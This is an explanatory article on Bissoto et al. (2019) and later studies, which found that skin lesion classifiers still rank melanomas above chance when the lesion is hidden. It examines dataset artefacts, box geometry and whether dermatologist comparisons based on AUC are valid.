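# Skin lesion classifiers tested with the lesion hidden: Bissoto et al. (2019)

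## The claim that classifiers diagnose skin cancer as well as dermatologists

Bissoto et al. (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained neural networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones using images in which a black rectangle hid the lesion. The networks still performed well above chance.

That result bears on the claim, made by other researchers since 2017, that a neural network can diagnose skin cancer from an image as well as a dermatologist can. Such a network, called a classifier here, gives a skin image a score for malignancy. Researchers hope to use classifiers to detect skin cancer early, above all melanoma, a cancer of the pigment cells. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) report in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* that melanomas make up fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but cause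 about three quarters of the deaths. Five-year survival is over 99% for the earliest stages and about 14% for the latest. An early melanoma can look very much like a nevus, an ordinary mole, and a doctor has to tell the two apart by eye before deciding whether to remove the lesion and send it to a pathologist.

### What a dermatologist looks for

Dermoscopy is the examination of skin through a lit magnifying lens held on or near it, and photographs taken this way are called dermoscopic images. Light reflecting off the skin's surface normally hides most of what lies beneath. Dermoscopy removes that reflection and makes deeper layers visible, according to the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) page for its image-analysis contests. Colour then indicates how deep the melanin is. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* (Mihulecea, Iancu and colleagues, 2023) associates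 black with melanin in the outermost layer of the skin, brown with melanin slightly lower down, and grey and blue with melanin in the dermis, the thick layer underneath. It associates white with fibrous tissue.

The best-known criteria, called ABCD, need no instrument and are explained in the American Academy of Dermatology's *What to look for*. Asymmetry means that one half of the spot is unlike the other. The border is irregular, scalloped or poorly defined, and the colour varies from one area to the next. The diameter of a melanoma is usually more than 6 millimetres by the time of diagnosis, but it can be smaller. In *Early diagnosis of cutaneous melanoma* (2004), Abbasi, Shaw and colleagues reviewed these criteria, kept the 6-millimetre guideline and added an E for "evolving", because a changing mole is more worrying than a stable one.

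Dermoscopy has stricter versions of the same ideas. In one, the examiner lays two perpendicular axes across the lesion, positioned to make it look as symmetrical as possible, and counts the axes on which it is still asymmetric. Stolz and colleagues found asymmetry on both axes in 96% of melanomas and 24% of benign lesions, according to the survey *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images*. Another method, the seven-point checklist, gives two points each for an atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines), a blue-white veil and an atypical pattern of blood vessels. It gives one point each for irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, off-centre dark patches, and signs that part of the lesion has regressed. Three points or more suggest melanoma. When Mihulecea and colleagues applied the checklist to 200 lesions, eight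 of the ten melanomas and 21 of the 190 nevi scored at least three points.

Nearly everything on these lists is a property of the lesion or its outline. The exception is change over time, which a single image cannot show. Doctors also ask whether the spot itches or bleeds, and consider the patient's age and where the spot is on the body. None of the lists gives points for healthy skin further out or anything else near the edge of the picture.

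### How a classifier learns the task

Labelled images of skin lesions are scarce by the standards of computer vision, so researchers seldom train a network on them from scratch. Esteva and colleagues started from Inception v3, a Google network already trained on about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories of object. This training produces layers that respond to edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for pictures of almost anything. The researchers replaced the final layer, which sorted images into the old categories, with one for skin diseases, and continued training all the layers on labelled lesions, a stage called fine-tuning. At each step the network scores some images, and an algorithm calculates how much each weight in the network contributed to the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Before training, they shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels, and they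 included rotated, cropped and flipped copies in the training set.

Older systems needed researchers to outline the lesion and design measurements of its shape and colour by hand. Esteva and colleagues gave their network only pixels and disease labels, without defining features such as borders or pigment networks. The advantage is that the network can learn visual patterns that nobody has thought to measure, but training also strengthens its response to any pattern that correlates with the label, anywhere in the image.

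### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that a doctor or classifier identifies as malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions identified as benign. The seven-point checklist had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 89%, according to the figures above.

A classifier gives each lesion a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a warning. Suppose it gives four malignant lesions scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four malignant lesions (sensitivity 75%) and clears four of the five benign ones (specificity 80%). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four malignant lesions but clears only three of the five benign ones, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 60%.

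Changing the threshold can raise either number at the expense of the other, so researchers also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the two against each other across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random malignant image scores higher than a random benign one. In the example, the malignant lesion scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 85%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The expected AUC does not depend on the proportion of cancers in the test set, which is useful because test sets contain a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees.

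### The two image collections

Two collections dominated this research when Bissoto and colleagues wrote. One, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, is a resource for teaching doctors, with a little over 1,000 cases of pigmented lesions. Each case includes a close-up photograph, a dermoscopic image, the diagnosis, a record of which checklist features are present, and a difficulty grade. Bissoto and colleagues suspected that the compilers had picked many of the easier cases as clear illustrations.

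The ISIC Archive is larger and less uniform. It gathers images taken with a variety of devices at leading clinics in several countries, and in 2019 it held more than 23,000 of them. ISIC put the public total at 549,575 in slides from 2025, and *IMA++* (2025), a paper on outlining lesions, calls it the world's largest collection of digital skin images. The Archive has supplied the images for a series of public contests since 2016, so a great many classifiers have been trained on it, tested on it, or both. Neither collection matched the mix of diagnoses in any real population, because melanomas are so rare among moles that a representative sample would contain hardly any to learn from.

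### The case for dermatologist-level performance

Esteva and colleagues made the claim famous. They assembled 129,450 images, including 3,374 dermoscopic ones, covering 2,032 diseases. Earlier datasets were about a hundred times smaller. In a modest first check, the network sorted images into benign, malignant and non-neoplastic (not a tumour at all) with 72.1% accuracy, compared with about 66% for each of two dermatologists. The researchers called this result inconclusive because doctors had labelled many of the images without a biopsy. For the main tests they used only biopsy-confirmed lesions, and they took care that no lesion appeared in both the training and the test images.

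| Test | Malignant images | Benign images | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or benign keratosis, ordinary photographs | 65 | 70 | 25 |
| Melanoma or nevus, ordinary photographs | 33 | 97 | 22 |
| Melanoma or nevus, dermoscopic images | 71 | 40 | 21 |

The dermatologists, all board-certified, said for each image whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. The researchers calculated one sensitivity and one specificity for each doctor from these answers and compared them with the network's curve. Most of the doctors fell below the curve. The network's AUC was above 91% on each of the three tasks, and it changed by less than three points when the researchers tested the network on the larger sets from which the test images came. In the dermoscopy test, the larger set had 1,010 images, only 88 of them malignant. A random draw of 140, the number the researchers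 started from, would have contained about 12 melanomas, so the sampling must have heavily favoured cancers. This doesn't distort the AUC, but it means the doctors judged a mix of cases quite unlike the patients they would see in a normal week.

A year later, *Man against machine* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2018) compared a newer Google network, Inception v4, with 58 dermatologists from 17 countries, 30 of them experts. It was a reader study, a test in which doctors and a classifier judge the same images. The doctors went through the 100 images twice. With only the dermoscopic image, they averaged a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%. With clinical information and close-up photographs as well, they averaged 88.9% and 75.7%, though the gain in sensitivity was small enough to be chance. When its threshold was set to match either of these sensitivities, the network had a specificity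 of 82.5%. For every 100 benign lesions, the doctors would have raised about 29 false alarms with the image alone and 24 with the extra information, compared with 17 or 18 for the network.

Haenssle and colleagues also compared AUCs, which were 0.86 for the network and 0.79 for the doctors. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a doctor who answers yes or no produces a single point instead of a curve. The area under two straight lines drawn through that point is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.79 for the doctors at the first level. A doctor who could have graded each lesion from 0 to 100 would probably have had a larger area, so the specificities are the better evidence, and they still favour the network.

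In 2018, the news site Medical Xpress ran a story headlined "Man against machine: AI is better than dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer". Specialists were drawing similar conclusions. According to ISIC, by 2018 the leading algorithms in its contests were consistently outperforming clinicians in reader studies. Its later contests moved on to harder problems, such as diagnoses absent from the training data.

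*Skin cancer classification via convolutional neural networks*, a systematic review by Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues (2021), found 19 reader studies involving melanoma published after the one by Esteva and colleagues. Eleven used dermoscopic images, six used ordinary clinical photographs and two used microscope slides of tissue. By the reviewers' count, classifiers did at least as well as clinicians in all 19. Different groups on several continents had built the networks and recruited the doctors. The reviewers acknowledge that publication bias may have contributed, since studies in which the network does worse are harder to publish, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

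### What the claim covers

The task in these studies was narrower than diagnosis. In 14 of the 19, doctors saw only a single image of the lesion. Eighteen took place in experimental settings, typically online questionnaires. In the one comparison where doctors recorded diagnoses while examining patients, the doctors did better than the classifier. A dermatologist with a patient in the room can check whether a mole looks different from its neighbours and ask how long it has been there. Haenssle and colleagues' second reader study, *Man against machine reloaded* (2020), compared 96 dermatologists with a commercial classifier. When the doctors had close-up photographs and written information as well as the dermoscopic image, their treatment decisions were level with the classifier's, with 94.1% sensitivity against 95% at the same specificity. The researchers concluded that comparisons based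 on one image per case are inadequate.

The choice of test images further limits the claim. Eight of the 13 studies with dermoscopic images or tissue slides tested the classifier only on images from the same collection as its training set. This makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned to recognize the disease or only quirks of the collection, because any quirk will be present in both the training and the test images. Haggenmüller and colleagues point to one large contest in which the best algorithms' lead over human experts shrank on images from a different source. They add that the ISIC images, which six of the 11 dermoscopic studies used for testing, came mostly from light-skinned patients in Europe, Australia and the United States.

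Esteva and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They restricted their comparison to images, noted that a dermatologist's impression draws on more than the look of one lesion, and left performance in a real clinical setting to further research. They did claim that the network was judging the lesion, and they published saliency maps as some evidence for this. These maps mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's error. They covered nine example images, one from each of nine disease classes. The dark areas of the maps were on the lesions, and the researchers concluded that the network ignored background and healthy skin. But nine maps are not many, none came from the dermoscopy test, and maps of this kind can't be used to determine how well a network would score from the surrounding skin alone.

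## What the networks scored when the lesion was hidden

Bissoto and colleagues hid the lesion and trained new networks on what was left to measure how well a network can classify images without the lesion. They removed one kind of clinical information at each stage.

### Four versions of each image

The first version was the full image. In the second, the researchers blacked out every pixel inside the lesion's outline. This removed the lesion's colours and all the structures dermatologists look for with a dermoscope, such as pigment networks and blue-white veils. The silhouette remained, so a network could still use the lesion's asymmetry, border and size.

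In the third version, a black rectangle covers the silhouette. This hides asymmetry and border irregularity, but a larger lesion needs a larger rectangle, so a network can still detect the lesion's size. To remove that cue, the researchers made every rectangle in the fourth version at least 250 by 250 pixels, centred on the lesion. The whole image is 299 by 299 pixels, so a 250-pixel square covers about 70% of it (250² / 299²). If the lesion is in the middle of the image, only a frame about 25 pixels wide is left.

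The fourth version still reveals a little about the lesion. When a lesion lies off-centre, part of the square falls outside the picture, so the square covers less than 70% of it, and the square's position shows where the lesion is. The researchers also left rectangles already larger than 250 pixels unchanged, so the largest lesions still stand out.

Badly drawn outlines could also have left slivers of lesion visible to the networks. The ISIC images came with reference outlines, but the Atlas has none, so the researchers used a separate network to draw outlines for its images. The 250-pixel square would still hide most of these slivers, though.

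### Training and testing

The experiment used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive and 872 dermoscopic images from the Atlas. Each showed a melanoma, a nevus or a seborrheic keratosis, a benign and often wart-like growth. The networks had to separate the melanomas from the other two. The ISIC sample was about a ninth of the Archive at the time, because the researchers wanted images that had maps of dermoscopic features, which they needed for a second experiment.

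All the networks were copies of Inception-v4, the design used in Haenssle's first reader study, and the researchers fine-tuned each for 60 passes through the training images. They used the weights from the last pass so that they could not pick a stopping point that suited the test images. At test time, the network scored 50 randomly flipped, rotated, cropped and tinted variants of each image, and the researchers averaged these to get the final score.

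The researchers ran three tests. For the first two, one on each collection, they drew ten random splits, with 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing. They used the same ten splits for all four versions, so no version could benefit from an easier split than the others. For the third, a cross-dataset test, they trained on all the ISIC images and tested on all the Atlas images, ten times.

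In every test, the researchers altered the training and test images in the same way. If a network was tested on boxed images, all the skin lesion images it was trained on were boxed too.

### The scores

The 2019 paper shows its scores in graphs. A follow-up study, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), gives the numbers for two of the three tests. The table lists the average AUC in percent and its spread over ten runs.

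| Image version | Cue removed at this step | ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | None | 86.3 ± 1.6 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| Lesion blacked out along its outline | Colour and inner structures | 77.3 ± 1.6 | 72.3 ± 1.1 |
| Boxed | Asymmetry and border | 77.1 ± 1.8 | 71.3 ± 1.8 |
| 70% boxed | Size, for most lesions | 71.1 ± 1.6 | 71.5 ± 0.7 |

The networks trained on full ISIC images reached an AUC of 86.3%, and those trained on the 70% boxed images still reached 71.1%, where chance is 50%. Bissoto and colleagues call this "shocking". In the follow-up, they overstate the result when they write that performance was maintained under the box, because it fell by 15 points on ISIC and by 12 in the cross-dataset test. An AUC of 71% is also far too low for a diagnostic tool, because given one melanoma and one benign lesion, the network would rank them in the wrong order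 29% of the time.

Most of the loss came at the first step, which hid the lesion's colours and inner structures. Hiding the outline as well made almost no difference. The score fell by a further 0.2 points on ISIC and 1.0 in the cross-dataset test, both less than the spread between runs. Bissoto et al. nevertheless take this drop as a sign that the border is essential for classification. Enlarging the box lowered the score by 6 points on ISIC but did not lower it in the cross-dataset test. The ISIC loss is hard to interpret because a larger box hides both the lesion's size and a good deal of skin.

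The cross-dataset column is more surprising. The networks trained on ISIC scored 71.5% on the Atlas, about the same as on ISIC itself. If they had learned only a peculiarity of the ISIC images, their scores on the Atlas should have fallen towards 50%. Whatever they learned from the edges of the ISIC pictures also holds in the Atlas, a teaching collection that other people put together for another purpose.

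As a check, the researchers trained and tested a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 50%. The other networks' scores therefore probably didn't come from a fault in the procedure that gave away the answers, or from the unequal numbers of benign and malignant images. The signal must have been in the visible pixels or in the shape and position of the black area.

Bissoto and colleagues also broke down the results by the Atlas's three grades of diagnostic difficulty. For easy and medium cases, scores were high on full images and fell as the researchers hid more. For the hardest cases, scores on full images were lower but still well above chance, and covering the lesion barely changed them. The researchers conclude that the networks had never learned the clinical patterns in these cases and were probably exploiting artefacts and other biases in the collections. That is plausible,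 but the networks could have scored similarly with and without the lesion while using different features.

### What follows for a network that can see the lesion

The experiment shows that the pictures contain information about the diagnosis outside the lesion, and that a standard network can find it. But a network trained on full images may not use this information, because it can also learn from the lesion, which is hidden in the boxed images.

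For the same reason, the background can't be credited with 21 of the full-image score's 36 points above chance. The lesion and its surroundings may carry overlapping information, and a network that sees both might rely almost entirely on the lesion. To find out, one has to change only the surroundings in the images given to a network trained on full images.

The 2019 paper is less careful about this distinction in places. Bissoto et al. write that dataset bias inflates their models' results, which is a claim about networks in general use. They had not tested this claim, though they had good reason to suspect it was true, because training reinforces any feature that helps. In slides on the follow-up study, they concluded that networks trained on full images "are less biased than previously thought (but they are still biased)".

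Bissoto et al. (2019) did not identify the source of the signal. They suspected artefacts introduced when the pictures were taken, and left the exact causes to future work. They thought the skin near the edge was unlikely to hold real medical information, since none of the diagnostic checklists has anything left to count there. This is a weak argument, because a checklist records what doctors have found useful and may leave out other informative features.

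### Adding clinical information instead of removing it

The second experiment went in the opposite direction. For each of the 2,594 ISIC images there were maps that marked where five dermoscopic attributes appeared: pigment network, negative network (a mesh of pale lines), streaks, globules and milia-like cysts (small whitish dots). Bissoto and colleagues gave this information to networks in three ways:

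- A grey map alone, with one shade for healthy skin, one for plain lesion and one for each attribute.
- The original colours, but only inside the marked areas, with the outline of the lesion kept as a mask.
- The full image with the grey map added as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue.

Bissoto et al. expected the full image with the map to do best, but it did no better than the full image alone. Both versions without the full image did worse than the images that showed only skin and a black shape or box over the lesion, even though the map gave the location of every marked attribute.

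The researchers took this as a sign that the collections might be destroying useful correlations as well as creating spurious ones. In the follow-up, they made the stronger claim that the networks had been unable to use the clinical features and had neglected them.

A more ordinary explanation is that the maps were not very informative. The seven-point checklist depends on whether pigment networks, streaks and globules are atypical or irregular, but the grey maps show only where they are. The maps also leave out the other four criteria, including the blue-white veil and atypical blood vessels. Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that the ISIC annotations are less detailed than those in the Atlas and that this may have limited the classifiers' performance.

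The maps may also have been redundant, because annotators drew them from the same pixels that the network already had. But according to Bissoto and colleagues, the best program for finding these attributes in the 2018 ISIC contest scored only about 0.3 on a measure of overlap with the annotators' maps, where 1 is a perfect match. So networks could not easily derive the maps from the images, and accurate maps should have added information. A score that low could also mean that the annotators were inconsistent, which would have made the maps poor training material. This experiment is much weaker evidence than the one with the boxes, because a failure to improve can have many causes, while a network that scores 71% without the lesion must be using information that remains in the image.

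### The comparison with 157 dermatologists

The result became known largely through a striking but invalid comparison with dermatologists. In their 2019 slides, Bissoto and colleagues compared the 71% that networks scored on ISIC with "all cogent information removed" to the 67% scored by 157 dermatologists. The paper won the best paper award at that year's ISIC workshop, and Avila still showed the 67% alongside the networks' scores in *7 Years at the Vanguard of Skin Lesion Analysis* (2021), a talk on her group's work.

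The 67% comes from *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists* by Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019). To create a public benchmark for classifiers, they picked 100 dermoscopic images at random from the ISIC Archive, 20 of melanomas and 80 of nevi, and sent them to doctors at 12 German university hospitals. For each image, the doctors chose either to reassure the patient or to proceed with a biopsy or further treatment. Their average sensitivity was 74.1% and their average specificity was 60.0%.

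Bissoto's group tested its networks on different images, and scores depend heavily on the images chosen. In a parallel survey by Brinker and colleagues, doctors scored 77% on 100 ordinary close-up photographs. Dermoscopy normally helps doctors diagnose better, so the researchers concluded that the result depended largely on which nevi and melanomas were in the set. *Computer algorithms show potential for improving dermatologists' accuracy to diagnose cutaneous melanoma* (2020) reports that eight dermatologists scored 74% and nine trainees 66% on another set of ISIC images, from the 2017 contest. The 58 dermatologists in Haenssle's first study scored 79%.

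Although the 157 readers were called dermatologists, 56% of them were junior physicians still in training. The junior physicians scored 66.5% and the senior physicians 67.7%, and none of the differences between groups of readers was statistically significant.

Asking doctors whether they would biopsy the lesion may also have lowered the figure. A sensible doctor will often biopsy a lesion that is probably benign, and this survey counted every such decision as an error. In *Results of the 2016 International Skin Imaging Collaboration International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging challenge*, Marchetti, Codella and colleagues (2018) asked eight dermatologists two questions about the same 100 images. The dermatologists scored 71% when asked whether the lesion was malignant and 68% when asked whether they would biopsy it.

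#### One yes-or-no answer understates the AUC

The biggest problem, which also affects Haenssle's comparison of AUCs, is that the networks gave graded scores while the doctors only answered yes or no. Brinker and colleagues' figure for the doctors is therefore the average of sensitivity and specificity, (74.1 + 60.0) / 2 = 67.1%.

A yes-or-no answer leaves out how confident the doctor is. A doctor who is nearly certain about a melanoma and mildly worried about a mole will say "biopsy" to both, so the two count as a tie, even though the doctor would have ranked them correctly. In the earlier example with nine lesions, the graded scores gave an AUC of 85%. Converting those scores to yes-or-no answers at a threshold of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80%. Their average is 77.5%, which is 7.5 points lower than the AUC from the graded scores.

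Marchetti and colleagues reported AUCs of 79% to 81% for the five best individual programs in the 2016 contest when they used graded scores. When they reduced the scores to yes or no, at the threshold that matched the dermatologists' sensitivity, the figures fell to between 65% and 72%. Each program lost between 7 and 14 points, more than the 4-point lead of the lesion-blind networks over the 157 doctors.

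A standard simplification gives a rough estimate of the doctors' AUC. It assumes that a reader's level of suspicion follows one bell curve for benign lesions and another, equally wide, for malignant ones. A reader with a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 60.0% would then have an AUC of about 74%, a little above the networks' 71%. The estimate depends on that assumption and does not correct for the difference in images, but it shows that the doctors could easily rank above the networks.

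*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) describes a related problem with averaging over many readers. A doctor who biopsies nearly everything and one who biopsies little can be equally skilled and sit at different points on the same curve. The curve bulges outwards, so the average of their two points falls inside it and makes the typical doctor look worse than either. Fitting a curve through all the readers avoids this. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer did so for the 22 dermatologists in Esteva's test with melanoma photographs, the area under the curve was 97%, compared with 94% for the network. They had to read the doctors' results off a published graph by eye, and the area depends partly on the shape of curve they assumed. Their figure therefore doesn't prove that the doctors were better, but it makes it hard to claim from averages that the network was.

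However, a network that could see the lesion, trained by Brinker's group on 12,378 dermoscopic images, outperformed 136 of the 157 doctors on the same 100 pictures. At the doctors' average sensitivity, the network had a specificity of 86.5%, compared with their 60.0%.

#### The seven-point checklist on the same images

A fairer comparison in the 2019 paper uses the seven-point checklist score that the Atlas records for every case, based on the features that human experts saw in the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues ranked the 872 Atlas images by this score and obtained an AUC of 91.7%. They contrasted this with the 67% from the benchmark and took the gap as evidence that the Atlas is biased towards textbook examples. It probably is, but part of the gap must come from comparing a graded score from 0 to 10 with yes-or-no answers.

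The cross-dataset networks ranked the same 872 images, also with graded scores. They reached 83.5% with the full image and 71.5% with the 70% box. The features that experts recorded from the lesion scored 20 points higher than the networks did using only the area around it, though these images suit the checklist.

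## What the networks could have been using

Under a 70% box, pictures differ only in the black rectangle and the strip of skin around it, yet the networks' AUC was still 71%. Four kinds of information could have produced that score:

- Some artefacts are plain to see. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues listed dark corners, marker ink, gel bubbles, colour charts, ruler marks and hair as suspects.
- The rectangle's size and position still give away something about the lesion.
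- The camera, the clinic or the procedure may leave traces too faint for people to notice.
- The surrounding skin may hold real medical information, though the researchers thought this unlikely.

The 2020 follow-up bears on all four. It can't fully separate them, but one of its tests isolates the rectangle.

### Giving every image the same background

For this test, Bissoto and colleagues treated everything outside the lesion's outline as background. They averaged the training images pixel by pixel into a single blurred picture, then replaced the background of every training and test image with the matching part of that picture. They then trained new networks with the same design, settings and data splits as in 2019.

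In a boxed image treated this way, the box hides the lesion and the skin is the same in every picture. Only the box's size, shape and position vary, so any score above 50% has to come from those. This is an inference from the design of the test. The follow-up doesn't state it, although it does name lesion size and position as cues the networks picked up from boxed images.

| Image version | ISIC, same background (AUC, %) | Points lost | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas, same background (AUC, %) | Points lost |
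|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 81.5 | 4.8 | 77.1 | 6.4 |
| Lesion blacked out along its outline | 72.7 | 4.6 | 69.0 | 3.3 |
| Boxed | 67.0 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 4.1 |
| 70% boxed | 59.8 | 11.3 | 64.1 | 7.4 |

On ISIC, the score for 70% boxed images fell from 71.1% to 59.8%, losing a little over half of its margin above chance. The score for ordinary boxes fell from 77.1% to 67.0%, losing over a third of its margin. The box alone therefore gives a network a modest advantage, even in the version meant to hide the lesion's size.

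The box's geometry was more useful in the cross-dataset test, where two thirds of the margin remained (14.1 of 21.5 points). This makes it less surprising that the 2019 networks did as well on the Atlas as on ISIC, since melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions across datasets.

Whether size counts as a spurious cue is debatable. Dermatologists also use diameter, but they measure it in millimetres. Bissoto and colleagues point out that no guideline keeps lesion sizes comparable across images. A small mole photographed at high magnification can fill as much of the frame as a large melanoma photographed at low magnification. The size of the box therefore depends on both the lesion's true size and the photographer's framing, and a network cannot separate the two.

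In the follow-up, the researchers also chose a few images with conspicuous artefacts and retrieved the images with the most similar internal representations in the networks. Networks trained on boxed images grouped lesions by size and position much more than networks trained on full images did. One group contained several images with coloured patches stuck to the skin. The patches were not visible in the network's input, but the lesions had similar positions in the frame. These examples were hand-picked, but they are consistent with the scores.

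Covering the lesion's silhouette with a box lowered the score on ISIC by only 0.2 points in 2019, but by 5.7 points (from 72.7% to 67.0%) when the backgrounds were identical. So the outline did carry information, and in 2019 the networks had apparently used something in the background to make up for losing it. For the same reason, the 11.3-point drop under the 70% box reflects only what the background added to the information in the box's geometry. The background may contain more information than that, some of it overlapping with the information in the geometry.

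With the lesion visible, networks lost only 4.8 points on ISIC when the background was replaced, because they could do without most of it. But the researchers retrained the networks on the altered images, so this figure doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses the background when it is there. Some artefacts also remained, since hairs, gel bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion. And because the test replaced background rulers, camera traces and healthy skin together, it can't show which accounted for the lost points.

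### Seven artefacts labelled by hand

To look for specific culprits, Bissoto and colleagues went through all the ISIC and Atlas images from the 2019 experiment and recorded the presence of seven artefacts. These were dark corners, hair, the visible edge of the gel used in dermoscopy, bubbles in the gel, rulers, ink, and patches applied to the skin. (Hair belongs to the patient and not to the photograph, but it can obscure a lesion in much the same way.)

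They then calculated how strongly each artefact correlated with malignancy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For each artefact, they trained a separate network on ISIC to detect it, first in full images and then in images with 90% of the pixels hidden. The table combines the correlations from their slides with the detection scores from the paper.

| Artefact | Correlation with malignancy | Detection AUC, full ISIC images (%) | Detection AUC, ISIC, 90% hidden (%) | Detection AUC, Atlas, 90% hidden (%) |
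|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 95.6 | 80.7 | 92.7 |
| Hair | −0.08 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 71.4 |
| Gel borders | −0.10 | 93.4 | 79.6 | None in Atlas |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | 85.3 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| Rulers | 0.10 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 62.3 |
| Ink | −0.07 | 97.8 | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Patches | −0.13 | 98.2 | 97.9 | None in Atlas |

The correlations are small. Suppose that a fifth of the lesions are malignant and half of all images contain a ruler. A correlation of 0.10 then means a ruler appears in 60% of the malignant images and 47.5% of the benign ones. Ranking the images by whether they contain a ruler would give an AUC of 56%, far below the networks' 71%.

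Bissoto and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The networks may combine many weak correlations into a considerable bias, or the bias may come from differences in equipment or procedure that machines can detect but people can't. The researchers find the second more probable, but note that both could be true.

The first reading deserves more credit than Bissoto et al. give it, because seven weak cues could plausibly account for a good part of the ISIC score. A rough calculation assumes that the seven artefacts occur independently, that a fifth of the lesions are malignant, and that the combined evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, as in the estimate for the 157 doctors. The squares of the seven correlations add up to about 0.055, which corresponds to an AUC of about 66%, or 63% if half the lesions were malignant. The calculation also assumes that the network recognizes every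 artefact perfectly, which it can't do under a box, but the box's geometry would add some information.

Artifacts explain the Atlas results less well. The Atlas contains no patches or gel borders, which have two of the strongest correlations with malignancy in the table. The detectors for rulers and ink also transferred badly. With 90% of the image hidden, the ruler detector scored 62.3% on the Atlas, and the ink detector did no better than chance. Networks trained on ISIC are unlikely to have relied mainly on rulers and ink at the edge of the picture, because they ranked the Atlas lesions just as well. Dark corners are a better candidate, because their detector scored 92.7% on the Atlas, but their correlation with malignancy is only 0.08.

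The detection scores show that networks trained on artefact labels can learn to recognize artefacts from very little of an image. They do not show that networks trained on diagnoses use artefacts, because that training favours using rulers only to the extent that rulers help predict malignancy. A detector can also rely on features that tend to accompany an artefact. If one clinic supplied most of the pictures with patches, for example, anything typical of that clinic's pictures would help to find them.

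Some later papers are more definite about the 2019 result than the evidence allows. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on making skin diagnosis fairer and more robust, cites the experiment as implicating rulers, ink, hair and frame borders. Bissoto et al. suspected most of these, but their experiment didn't test any of them separately.

Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, produced better artefact labels for a larger set of images, the 25,331 from the 2019 ISIC contest. They found dark corners or similar shading in 9,187 images (36%), ruler marks in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). Ink is so rare that it could hardly explain much of a network's overall ranking on that collection, even if it closely tracked the diagnosis. Wegley and colleagues didn't test any classifiers.

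### Faint traces and the surrounding skin

The evidence for invisible traces is mostly indirect. They are inferred because the visible artefacts seem too weak to explain the networks' performance. An incomplete list of visible artefacts weakens that inference, and the seven yes-or-no labels leave out much that a person could see, including the colour of the lighting, the sharpness of the picture and the width of the dark corners.

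A more direct approach is to give networks pieces of background too small to contain much else. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut squares of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and centres of images in 13 cancer collections. One collection contained 10,015 dermoscopic images, taken at two sites over more than 20 years. On the corner squares from these images, four different networks all scored 93.42% accuracy, whichever corner the researchers used. These identical results suggest that the networks were classifying every lesion as benign, which gives high accuracy when cancers are rare.

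Okonoda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 458 images in each class, where this strategy would score 50%. They report accuracies above 90% in many cases, even from background squares. That is hard to reconcile with the 71% that Bissoto's networks reached using the whole edge of the picture, although the images and the measure were different. A corner square would also show a dark corner, so the cue could have been visible. The result is a reason to look harder for camera and clinic effects, but it doesn't establish them.

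Doctors remove suspicious lesions and often just monitor harmless ones, and they may photograph the two groups differently. *DDxBasis* (2026) tested whether a skin classifier relied on this difference by comparing how well it ranked lesions when the usual link between excision and diagnosis held and when the link was reversed. The gap in AUC stayed below 5 points, the threshold for reliance that the researchers had set in advance. This rules out a large effect of one variable in one classifier, which could see the lesion, unlike the networks tested with the lesion hidden.

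Real medical information in the surrounding skin is the least tested of the four explanations. The 2019 paper dismissed it, but also mentioned that a network could still use blood vessels in the skin after the lesion is blacked out. By 2020, Bissoto and colleagues had softened their position and advised against simply discarding the background, because it might hold legitimate context for the diagnosis.

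The texture and hairiness of nearby skin give hints about the patient's age and the location of the lesion. A network that used these hints would be using real risk factors, though it might also learn how a particular collection happened to sample its patients. Researchers could test the networks on images with a box covering the lesion, within groups of patients who are the same age, have lesions on the same part of the body, and were photographed with the same equipment. If the score fell to 50%, these three factors together would explain the signal, while a higher score would mean that something else in the images contributed.

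### Trap sets

In the follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues also sorted images into "trap sets". They strengthened the correlations between artefacts and malignancy in the training images and reversed most of them in the test images. The correlation with malignancy rose from 0.10 in the original data to 0.41 in the training set for rulers, and from 0.08 to 0.30 for dark corners. The reversed correlations will mislead a network that relies on artefacts but should not affect one that ignores them.

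The trap misled both networks. Inception-v4, the design used in 2019, scored 52.6% on the test set, barely better than guessing. ResNet18, a smaller network, scored 44.7%, which is worse than guessing.

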